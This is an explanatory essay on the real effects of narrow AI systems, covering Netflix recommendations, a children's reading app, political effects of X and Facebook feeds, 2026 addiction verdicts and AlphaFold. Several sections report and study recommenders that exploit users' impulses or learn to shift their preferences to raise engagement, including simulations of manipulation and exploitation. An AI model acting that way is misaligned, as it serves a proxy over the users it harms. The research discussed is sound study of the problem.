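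The targeting share depends on the assumption that a title's bonus is the same for everybody. Under that assumption, fans respond more strongly only because of the shape of the model's probability formula. In reality, a recommendation might matter more to less keen viewers, since a keen fan might have found the show anyway. The experiment compared totals for each title, so it provides little evidence about which viewers responded. Zielnicki and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations don't capture how people differ in responsiveness.

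Targeted recommendations help moderately popular titles most. Nearly everyone might enjoy a big hit, so carefully choosing who to recommend it to gains little. An obscure title has few potential fans and too little viewing data to identify them. A title in between may have many potential fans with particular tastes, and many of them would never find it on their own.

A separate trial supports this without relying on the choice model. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix randomly assigned 8.56 million subscribers to two groups, freezing the recommender for one and continuing to update it for the other. Aridor and colleagues found that the updates moved viewing away from the most-watched 5 per cent of titles. Most of that viewing went to other titles in the top half of the popularity ranking, and viewing of the bottom half hardly changed.

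### Returns to a better model

If engagement with Netflix's current recommendation system is set at 100, ranking titles by popularity gives 88 and matrix factorisation gives 96. Matrix factorisation, a method from the 2000s, therefore supplies two-thirds of what personalisation adds, and everything Netflix has adopted since supplies the other third. This looks like diminishing returns.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. People who already watch most evenings can't watch on many more, so engagement can only rise so far. A much better model may change what people watch more than whether they watch, and the large difference in concentration between the current system and matrix factorisation suggests that it has. It's also not clear that progress has stalled. In the trial by Aridor and colleagues, two months of updates raised the number of days on which people watched something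 by 0.21 per cent, and viewing hours by 0.37 per cent. At that pace, the number of days would rise by 4 per cent in a little over three years, whereas the simulated 4 per cent gain covers about ten years. The comparison is rough, because one figure comes from a trial and the other from a simulation, and the two months may not be typical.

Netflix is still finding gains from new designs. In *GenPage*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the company's chain of ranking models with one transformer that generates the entire homepage. They report a "substantial lift" in engagement in live tests. In their offline tests, giving the model more information about the user and the request helped more than making it bigger.

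A more capable recommender is still worth building, but its gains are limited by how much there is to watch, how much the company knows about each viewer and how much free time people have. Medicine and science have no obvious equivalent of the last limit, so the 4 per cent figure is poor evidence about the returns to better narrow systems in those fields.

### A reading app for children

Personalisation might do more good in education than in entertainment. *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2022) reports a two-week randomised trial on Freadom, an app of short illustrated stories for Indian children learning to read English. In one section of the app, one group of the 7,750 children got stories chosen by matrix factorisation, while the other got the editors' usual selection. A child scored 1 for finishing a story, 0.5 for starting it and 0.3 for opening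 its description.

Engagement was 60 per cent higher in the personalised section and 14 per cent higher across the whole app. The second figure matters more because children could have moved to the personalised section from other parts of the app. Its standard error is 7 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 28 per cent. The results cover only the 3,023 children who opened the app during the trial. On average, personalisation added about two and a half minutes of reading per child over the fortnight. In the personalised section, almost all of the gain was among children whose earlier choices had been unusual, as one would expect if the editors were already serving common tastes well.

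These results are closer to Netflix's than they first appear. Going from popularity ranking to matrix factorisation would raise Netflix's engagement from 88 to 96, or about 9 per cent, which is well within the uncertainty around 14 per cent. The outcomes differ, and selection by editors is not the same as ranking by popularity, but in both cases a simple method of personalisation produced a sizeable gain over having none.

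The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure learning. Freadom's makers assume that children who read more stories learn more English. That is plausible, but the trial cannot show whether any child's reading improved, or what the children would otherwise have done with the time.

In a follow-up, *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization*, Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2026) tracked engagement over five months of wider use. For children who began receiving recommendations in that period, the effect was about 2.5 times as large as in the trial. It was concentrated in their first weeks, which the researchers attribute to children using up the stories that suited them best. After that, adding stories would have helped more than improving the algorithm.

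### Value to the firm and value to the user

Five of the six people who wrote the Netflix valuation worked for the company and hold a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor. Outsiders could hardly have done the work, since it needed Netflix's data and control of its homepage. The authors' ties to Netflix matter mostly for their choice to measure engagement, which interests the company because people who watch more tend to keep subscribing.

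Someone who now watches Netflix on 200 days a year would watch on about 192 if it used matrix factorisation. The eight extra days are worth something to Netflix, but their value to the viewer depends on whether watching was better than what they would otherwise have done. Zielnicki and colleagues argue that higher retention should reflect some benefit to consumers, but they decline to make precise claims about that benefit. Their model can't distinguish a person who discovers a film they love from one who settles for whatever is at the top of the screen.

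Viewing can rise even when recommendations don't improve. In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), half of 76 Netflix users turned off autoplay, which starts the next episode automatically. They watched an average of 21 minutes less a day than they otherwise would have, though the recommendations had not changed. Participants disagreed about whether autoplay's convenience was worth its effects.

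Netflix's thumbs-up button gives slightly better evidence. Aridor and colleagues found that two months of updates led people to give 0.57 per cent more positive ratings and finish 1.3 per cent more titles, but the share of plays that earned a thumbs-up fell slightly. They suggest that better recommendations led people to watch more titles they enjoyed, and also some extra titles they liked less.

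When people pay for each item, economists can estimate consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and the actual price. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024) did this in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, using a randomised experiment at a large online retailer. Personalised rankings raised consumer surplus substantially compared with a bestseller list, even though the retailer's algorithm also gave some weight to profit. This is the strongest evidence here that a recommender can benefit its users as well as its owner.

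A recommender that maximises its owner's profit still serves users less well than one designed for them. In *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) randomised both the prices and the screen positions of films on a pay-per-film television service with more than 600,000 households. People were less sensitive to price when a film was in a prominent position, so the firm could profit by choosing which films to put there. In simulations based on these results, a recommender designed for profit gave consumers 8.44 per cent less surplus than one designed for them, but no less than several recommenders in common use. Netflix does not charge per film, but it could favour titles that are cheap for it to show or that keep people subscribed.

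In a laboratory study, Schleef (2026) measured participants' preferences before they chose with the help of different algorithms, so the study did not have to infer what people want from choices a platform had led them to make. Judged by those earlier preferences, participants chose better with an algorithm built solely for their benefit than with a biased one. They were willing to pay for the better algorithm, though the amounts varied widely.

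Jusypenko and Paliński (2023), in *What is personalization worth for Netflix users*, gave about 1,000 Netflix users hypothetical choices between convenience and privacy, and estimated that about 35 per cent belonged to a group that would rather switch personalisation off. Answers to hypothetical questions can differ from what people do, but measuring engagement would not reveal this preference, because someone who dislikes being profiled may still watch what Netflix recommends.

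## Social media feeds: what happens when engagement is the target

Netflix earns most of its money from subscriptions, while most social media companies sell their users' attention to advertisers. The companies want to keep people entertained, but *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that this aim is too general to determine which post someone should see next. In practice they rank posts largely by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and watch time. This proxy fails when people act on impulses they don't endorse, because a feed can then predict its users' behaviour accurately and still serve them badly.

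### Why behaviour can misreport preference

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces a mathematical model of scrolling with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

In the model, each person has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the post on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and the researchers treat its preferences as the person's real ones. After each post, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to the person. But each post also has a probability p of appealing to system 1, and then the person scrolls on without deciding to. The researchers call p the "moreishness"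 of the content. If v is the average value of a post the person still wants, and W is the value of spending the same time on something else, then

expected posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session the person wants. The second covers the scrolling after that.

With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, a person views 10 posts on average and gets a benefit of 10 if nothing is moreish (p = 0). If p rises to 0.8, they view 14 posts and the benefit falls to 6. At p = 10/11, they view 20 posts and the benefit is zero. If p goes any higher, system 2 foresees a loss and the person stops opening the app. So when a company can change only moreishness, the content that produces the longest sessions gives users no benefit.

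The company could also have doubled the session by making posts that stay interesting for longer. With p = 0 and q = 0.95, the person again views 20 posts, but the benefit is 20. A trial that measured only session length would give the same result for both changes.

Posts that are hard to stop reading are often more enjoyable too. If v = 2 + p in the example to reflect this, the benefit climbs from 10 to about 14.7 at p = 0.68, then falls to zero at p = 0.95. Engagement would be a good guide to benefit only until p reaches about 0.68.

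The company in this model wants its users to be happy, and makes them worse off only because it assumes their behaviour shows what they want. Advertising gives real companies a further reason to do the same. The model shows how a feed could be like a bowl of chips, but not whether any particular feed is. It also assumes that system 2 is right, although people sometimes feel guilty about an evening they had good reason to enjoy.

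### What people click on and what they say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 survey of 806 Twitter users about the posts in their own feeds. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about each post, including whether the person wanted to see posts like it.

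People rated the algorithm's posts higher overall than the chronological ones, but only by 0.06 standard deviations (SD), well below the 0.2 SD that conventionally counts as a small effect. They wanted the political posts it chose less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. So the algorithm was much better at increasing time spent than at showing users what they said they wanted.

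The algorithm's posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD each. Among political posts, the ones the algorithm selected expressed more anger by 0.75 SD, the largest effect in the study. Readers felt worse about their opponents after reading the algorithm's posts, by 0.17 SD. The comparison feed came from accounts the users had chosen to follow, so their choice of accounts alone can't explain the difference. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The researchers sampled their feeds at one moment, so the study can't show whether the feelings lasted.

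The survey of 715 X users' values suggests that the gap may come from what the For You feed amplifies. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared each person's ranking of 19 values, such as tradition and caring, with the values their feed expressed. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and −1 opposite ones. People's values had an average correlation of 0.30 with posts from accounts they followed, but a correlation of −0.15 with what For You amplified from those accounts.

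Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched people's values, but replies were almost uncorrelated with that match (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). This fits the idea that angry replies skew the algorithm's recommendations, but the evidence is thin. It comes from 961 actions by 149 people, and replies were only 6.8 per cent of engagement. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

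The mismatch was also larger for Democrats than for Republicans, a difference that an average over all users would have hidden. The correlation between people's values and what the feed amplified was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

### Do feeds change political attitudes?

In the best-known early experiments, run during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. The political content of the feeds changed substantially and people used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no change in political attitudes or polarisation.

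Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, suspected that by the time a study switches an algorithm off, it may be too late to see the algorithm's effects. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, they randomly assigned US users to the algorithmic For You feed or the chronological Following feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 24 per cent had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives these effects in standard deviations.

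| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are. People who switched to For You were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively than people who stayed on the chronological feed.

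The researchers also recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common in For You than in the chronological feed, and liberal posts 3 per cent more common. Posts by news organisations were 58 per cent less common, and posts by political activists 27 per cent more common. People who switched to For You began following more conservative activists. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts they found through it, which would explain why switching off changed so little.

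This explanation is plausible but not certain, because participants had chosen their original feeds. Those on the chronological feed were older and better educated, for instance. Adjusting for such differences left the results much the same, but the two groups may also have differed in ways nobody recorded. The "switched on" results come from only about 1,200 people and concern X's 2023 algorithm, which X has since replaced.

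Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) made a more specific change to feeds in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Their study, which *Science* published in 2025, used a browser extension to rearrange the For You feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the months before the 2024 election. A large language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and marked any post with at least four of them. After three days of normal use, the extension moved marked posts down for some people and added them higher up for others for a week. The researchers deleted no posts because they were wary of censorship, one of them told Northeastern University.

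People rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. But the estimates are imprecise, and the first could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Anger while scrolling also moved by about 5 points out of 100 in each direction, but the final survey showed no sign of this.

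Several differences between these experiments help explain why their results differ. Meta's researchers turned off the algorithm for people who had already used it, and the same change had no measurable effect on X. A chronological feed also alters many things at once, including how much news and entertainment people see, so some effects may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile posts and found an effect on feelings between the parties, while Gauthier and colleagues found none. Opinions on current events are probably easier to shift in seven weeks than party loyalty. Milli and colleagues asked for reactions straight after each post, when any effect should be strongest. Facebook in 2020 also had different posts, users and owners from X in 2023.

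None of these experiments can measure the effect of ranking on what people write. If angry posts reach more readers, authors may write more of them, and those posts will also appear in the chronological feeds that researchers use for comparison. The true effect of ranking could therefore be larger than any of these estimates.

A shift of 0.12 SD is slight for one person. But among a million people like those who switched For You on, a drop of 7.4 percentage points would mean 74,000 fewer with a positive view of Zelensky. People will disagree about whether a move towards conservative opinions is a harm, but fewer would defend a feed that makes them angrier and colder towards their neighbours. The software only chose and ordered posts. A system this narrow can still do harm at scale because the scale depends on how many people use it.

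### Do recommenders learn to change their users?

Feeds exploit tendencies people already have. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the stronger claim that recommenders which maximise clicks learn to change their users, because it is easier to find things that more predictable people will click on.

Whether a recommender has this incentive depends on its training. Suppose someone clicks on 30 per cent of the posts in a varied feed. If the feed switched to angry political posts, they would click on 20 per cent of the first 100, then acquire a taste for them and click on 50 per cent of the rest. A system trained to win the next click would keep the varied feed, because switching would immediately reduce clicks. A system trained to maximise clicks over 1,000 posts would switch, because that brings 470 clicks instead of 300. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and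 error which actions lead to the most reward over time, can produce the second kind of recommender.

Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems*, agree that training over long periods creates an incentive to manipulate, but add that short-sighted systems can change people too. A feed that shows chess because chess gets clicks may turn a casual player into an enthusiast, even though nobody trained it to. So they would rather not solve the problem by making every recommender short-sighted.

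Their alternative begins with a model, trained on records of past use, that predicts how an unreleased recommender would change people's preferences. The designers then choose a "safe policy", a way of recommending whose effects they trust, to define a region of acceptable behaviour. Finally, they train the new recommender to stay within that region while still seeking engagement. In simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulation, such as making users more predictable, and still got engagement.

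The simulated users changed according to rules the researchers had written, and real people may not follow those rules. Somebody also has to decide which policy is safe. Even a chronological feed may be a questionable choice, because on X that feed included some accounts people had found through the algorithm.

A simulation by Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, concerns exploitation instead. Their users have fixed tastes, so nothing changes them. Each day a recommender picks one of 1,000 videos. Five features of a video relate to what the user enjoys, such as its genre and story, and five to tricks that keep people watching, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user watches to the end is

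P(watch) = exp(−a² − b²)

where a is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and b is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user's benefit is 10 − 100a², with zero standing for whatever else they might have done. The tricks affect watching but not benefit.

Suppose one video has a² = 0.05 and b² = 0.5, which gives a 58 per cent chance of watching and a benefit of 5. Another has a² = 0.15 and b² = 0.05, which gives an 82 per cent chance of watching and a benefit of −5. A recommender that maximises viewing picks the second video.

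Across 150 simulated users, a recommender with information about both their tastes and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77 per cent of its videos, with an average benefit to them of about −2.4. With a recommender that always chose the video the user would most enjoy, users finished only 46 per cent, but the average benefit was about +3. A third recommender started with information about users' tastes and had to learn their weaknesses from what they watched, and the benefit to users fell as it learned more.

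The negative figure depends on a benefit formula that Gorman and Armstrong chose, and a more generous formula could make both numbers positive. The ranking would stay the same because only one system picks for enjoyment. Gorman and Armstrong also draw on an earlier proof that behaviour alone can't reveal what an irrational person wants. The guest who empties the bowl might love chips and be acting sensibly, or might regret every handful and lack self-control. More data on chip-eating can't show which is true without an assumption about how the guest makes decisions.

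Real-world evidence for Russell's claim is weak. The X experiment shows that a feed can change whom people follow and what they think, but not that the software learned to cause these changes because they made people easier to predict. None of the field experiments above measured predictability. X's published ranking model predicts reactions to individual posts, so it has little of the long-term incentive Russell describes. A company might restore some of that incentive by keeping whichever version of a feed raised usage over several months.

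An earlier and more popular version of this worry was that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to extreme videos. Milli and colleagues note that later studies found many viewers reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites. Russell's argument is a good reason to be careful with long-term training, but nobody has shown that it describes a feed in use.

### Serving people's considered wishes

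In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon proposed building recommenders around what people would want if they had more information and more time to think. Users might tell the system in ordinary language that they hoped to get fit or see more of their friends. Or the system could show them once a month how they had divided their time between topics such as politics and sport, and let them set the division they would prefer.

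An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender replied that the charge of misalignment was unclear because nobody had said how to measure alignment. The engineer added that people would surely prefer Netflix's recommendations to random ones, that few people rate anything, and that controls often fail because hardly anyone uses them. The engineer also asked whether, if following people's stated wishes made more of them cancel, that would mean they had never really wanted Netflix. Netflix earns money from subscriptions, so in theory its interests should match whatever people are willing to pay for.

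Subscriptions are weaker evidence than this suggests. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a person keeps using a service as long as the benefit is above zero, so in the worked example they would stay whether the benefit was 10 or almost nothing. Retention shows that users consider a service better than no service, but not that it is close to as good as it could be. Beating random recommendations is a similarly low standard.

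The engineer was right to ask for a measure, and researchers now have some partial measures. Milli and colleagues asked about individual posts, Epstein and colleagues asked about general values, and Schleef recorded preferences before an algorithm could influence them. These measures can give different results, because someone can value tolerance and still want to see posts that mock their opponents.

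Milli and colleagues also ranked the roughly 20 posts each person had judged by how much that person said they wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility fell a great deal and readers did not see more posts from their own side. This is a small test, because the researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them.

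Companies may lose less from such changes than one would expect. According to Milli and colleagues, 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that many companies already predict users' survey answers and use those predictions in ranking, and that this can improve retention. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent when they moved hostile posts down the feed, though their trial could have missed a small loss. But survey answers are far rarer than clicks, so they are harder to predict and engagement still counts most in ranking.

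Vendrov and Nixon guessed that if better recommenders improved people's experience while using them by 1 per cent, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life annually. The figure is large mostly because people spend so many hours on these services, and Vendrov had very little confidence in the estimate. In 2021 they added that the evidence linking recommenders to concrete harms was weak and speculative. The experiments on X have since strengthened that evidence, mainly for politics.

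### The verdicts of 2026

The main legal findings concern children. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). The plaintiff was a young woman who says she became addicted to the platforms as a child. The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Mealey's, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026).

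Her lawyers based the case on how the companies had designed their services, not on what other users had posted. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the jury thought the companies had deliberately made the apps addictive, and that executives knew this and failed to protect young users. The approach matters more than the $6 million because thousands of similar cases are waiting.

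A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million. According to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, that jury's central finding was that Meta had misled users about safety, which is a different wrong from addictive design.

Meta and Google reject the Los Angeles verdict. Google's spokesman said the case misunderstood YouTube, which he called a streaming platform, not a social media site (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and by mid-July both companies were challenging it again (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026). Meta has filed an appeal.

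The verdict concerns one person's injuries and two companies' conduct. It doesn't establish how common such injuries are, or how much of the harm came from ranking rather than other parts of the design. Evidence on well-being in general is mixed. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being from switching X's algorithm on or off, but they studied adults for only seven weeks, while the plaintiff's case concerned childhood use.

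If the verdict stands, companies will have a financial reason to change their designs, and some changes, such as new score weights, are easy to make. Harm from a feed can last, as shown by the accounts people kept following, but courts and companies can still respond to it, which they could not do after the catastrophe that opponents of superintelligence fear.

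## AlphaFold: what a specialised system did for biology and medicine

AlphaFold is a series of neural networks from Google DeepMind that predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Like X's ranking model, it does one kind of task, but its objective is much closer to what its users want, because DeepMind trained it on shapes measured in laboratories and biologists want accurate shapes. It is the best-known case of a narrow system with large benefits, though so far laboratories have gained much more from it than patients have.

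### The protein structure problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does in a cell and which drugs can bind to it. DNA sequencing cheaply reveals the order of the amino acids, but measuring the shape of one protein can take months to years and cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026). Since the 1970s, researchers have solved about 130,000 unique structures, while databases hold hundreds of millions of sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that even for human proteins, experiments had covered only 17 per cent of the amino acids by 2021.

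In principle a computer could find the shape by simulating the forces between atoms, but the calculation is impractical for even a moderately large protein. A shortcut is to compare related proteins from different species. Suppose positions 20 and 75 touch in the folded protein and have opposite electric charges that hold them together. A mutation that changes one charge may stop the protein from working unless a second mutation changes the other, so over millions of years the two positions tend to change together. Among 1,000 related proteins, perhaps 500 have a positive charge at position 20 and 500 have a negative charge at position 75. If the positions varied independently, about 250 proteins would have both of these charges. If 480 do, the positions are probably close together in space, even though 54 other amino acids separate them along the chain.

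That inference can go wrong. Related species share many features simply because they inherited them, and a chain of touching amino acids can link two positions that never touch each other. A prediction program has to combine thousands of these unreliable hints into one physically possible shape.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the version that did this well. Given a new sequence, the software searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table, with a row for each protein and a column for each position. It also sets up a second table with a cell for every pair of positions, so a protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers about how the two positions relate in space.

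The Evoformer, a network that adapts the transformer, then refines both tables through 48 blocks of layers. In each block, columns that vary together in the first table alter the matching cells of the second. The second table in turn influences which parts of the first the network draws on most. The network also considers positions in groups of three, because distances have to fit together. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be 12 apart. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

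Another part of the network turns the pair table into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts with all of them at the same point and orientation, and moves and rotates them into place over several rounds. The chain can break at this stage, so the network can correct one region without moving the rest, and a final physics-based step repairs the joints. The whole network runs again with its own output as an extra input. The right shape appears early for some proteins, but for Orf8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, the predicted structure changed several times and the network needed nearly all its layers.

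AlphaFold 2 also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Jumper and colleagues compared these scores with the actual accuracy of 10,795 predicted chains and found a correlation of 0.76. The scores are therefore useful for spotting predictions that may be wrong, though a high score doesn't guarantee accuracy.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold mainly to reduce the distance between predicted and measured atom positions. It then used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the measured structures. The training depended on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where experimenters had been depositing structures for decades.

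### The 2020 contest and AlphaFold 3

Since 1994, researchers have tested prediction programs in a contest known as CASP. As *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* explains, entrants predict structures while other groups are still measuring them, so no program can have seen the answers. Accuracy improved slowly until 2016, and difficult proteins remained out of reach. The usual measure of error is

error = √(average squared distance between predicted and measured positions)

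for one atom per amino acid, here leaving out the worst-fitting 5 per cent. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms and the next best entrant's was 2.8. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The contest covered only 87 protein domains, which are sections that fold more or less on their own. On 3,144 whole chains that laboratories published after AlphaFold's training data ended, the median error was 1.46 ångströms, which is worse than in the contest but still about one atom's width. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

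AlphaFold 2 couldn't show where most drugs would bind, because they are small molecules and it handled only proteins. AlphaFold 3, which Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, also models small molecules, DNA, RNA and ions, and how they fit together with proteins. According to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, its designers replaced the Evoformer with a simpler network that works on the pair table. The final stage now uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. It starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step.

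*Biomolecular Interaction Prediction* reports that AlphaFold 3 predicts how small molecules bind to a protein much more accurately than traditional docking programs, which try a molecule in many positions and score the fit. AlphaFold 3 is broader than its predecessor, but it still predicts only static structures. *Exploring the Power of Machine Learning in Analysing Protein–Protein Sequences* says that static prediction doesn't fully capture movement, flexibility or the chemical changes that cells make to finished proteins, and a drug's effect may depend on any of these.

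### What happened in the laboratories

DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute put more than 200 million predicted structures in a free database. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that its website had drawn about 4.5 million users by November 2025. The database had also gone out of date. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) found that 631 of its 20,504 full-length human entries, about 3 per cent, conflicted with the June 2025 version of the sequences they were meant to represent. The database had been behind for several years before Bertoni and colleagues' update brought it back into line with that version.

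Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, analysed 5 million papers, patents and protein structures. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49 per cent higher than a baseline of other structural biologists, and their structures were more often unlike known ones. Their output of papers rose by only 2.5 per cent. Google DeepMind supported the study, though Innovation Growth Lab says in *Impacts of AI in Science* (2025) that it kept full control of the method and the report.

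Hill and Stein, however, looked at every structure in the Protein Data Bank and found that the overall rate of experimental work had hardly changed since AlphaFold's release. Both findings can be true, because the labs that adopted AlphaFold may have been more ambitious and would have outperformed the others anyway. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to limit this problem, but matching can't remove unrecorded differences. The flat total suggests that some of the 45 to 49 per cent comes from differences between the labs that adopted the tool and those that didn't.

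Although AlphaFold's predictions are accurate, experimenters use them as a first draft rather than a replacement for experiments. X-ray measurements are easier to turn into a structure when researchers can start from a similar shape, which they used to lack for unusual proteins. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a digest of Hill and Stein's paper, reports that by the end of the study more than half of the structures with no experimentally solved relative started from an AlphaFold template. Hill and Stein add that the steady rate of experiments may be partly wasteful, since established scientists may prefer the work they trained for.

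Hill and Stein used a natural experiment to measure AlphaFold's wider effect on biology. Of about 570,000 well-studied proteins, 8 per cent already had a measured structure in 2021, so AlphaFold added little for them. It gave the other 92 per cent a predicted structure. After the release, basic research on those proteins rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the first group. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups alike, such as the pandemic.

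But this figure is relative, so it could partly reflect scientists moving from one protein to another. If papers on newly modelled proteins rose from 100 to 110 and papers on the others fell from 100 to 90, the relative increase would be 22 per cent with no increase in total research. Even so, a shift towards neglected proteins has some value, because biologists had often avoided them for lack of a structure. This is good evidence that a narrow system removed an obstacle in basic science.

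### From a structure to a drug

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so knowing the protein's shape can help chemists design a molecule that fits. But researchers first have to find out which protein matters in the disease. Once designed, the molecule goes through tests in cells and animals, a phase 1 trial for safety, a phase 2 trial for early signs of benefit, and a phase 3 trial large enough to show whether the drug works.

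Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug experiments on the newly modelled proteins in the three years after AlphaFold's release, though their estimate is noisy and leaves out work that companies keep private. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found more positive signs. Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles and 23 to 34 per cent more likely to be cited in patents, although the patent figure was about the same as for other major advances in the field. Citations show only that people doing later-stage work noticed the research, which may not have changed what they did.

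Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone further. The disease scars the lungs, and patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. The company Insilico Medicine developed the drug using specialised programs it had built. One used data from scarred tissue and the scientific literature to rank proteins by how likely they were to drive scarring, and picked out a protein called TNIK. Another generated molecules that might block it. It took about 18 months to get from the search for a target to a candidate drug, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, and a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people raised no major safety concerns.

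The phase 2a trial gave 71 patients in China either a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that forced vital capacity, the most air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the 17 on placebo. Doctors regard about 80 ml as a difference that matters to patients, so the 119 ml gap would be a substantial benefit if it is real.

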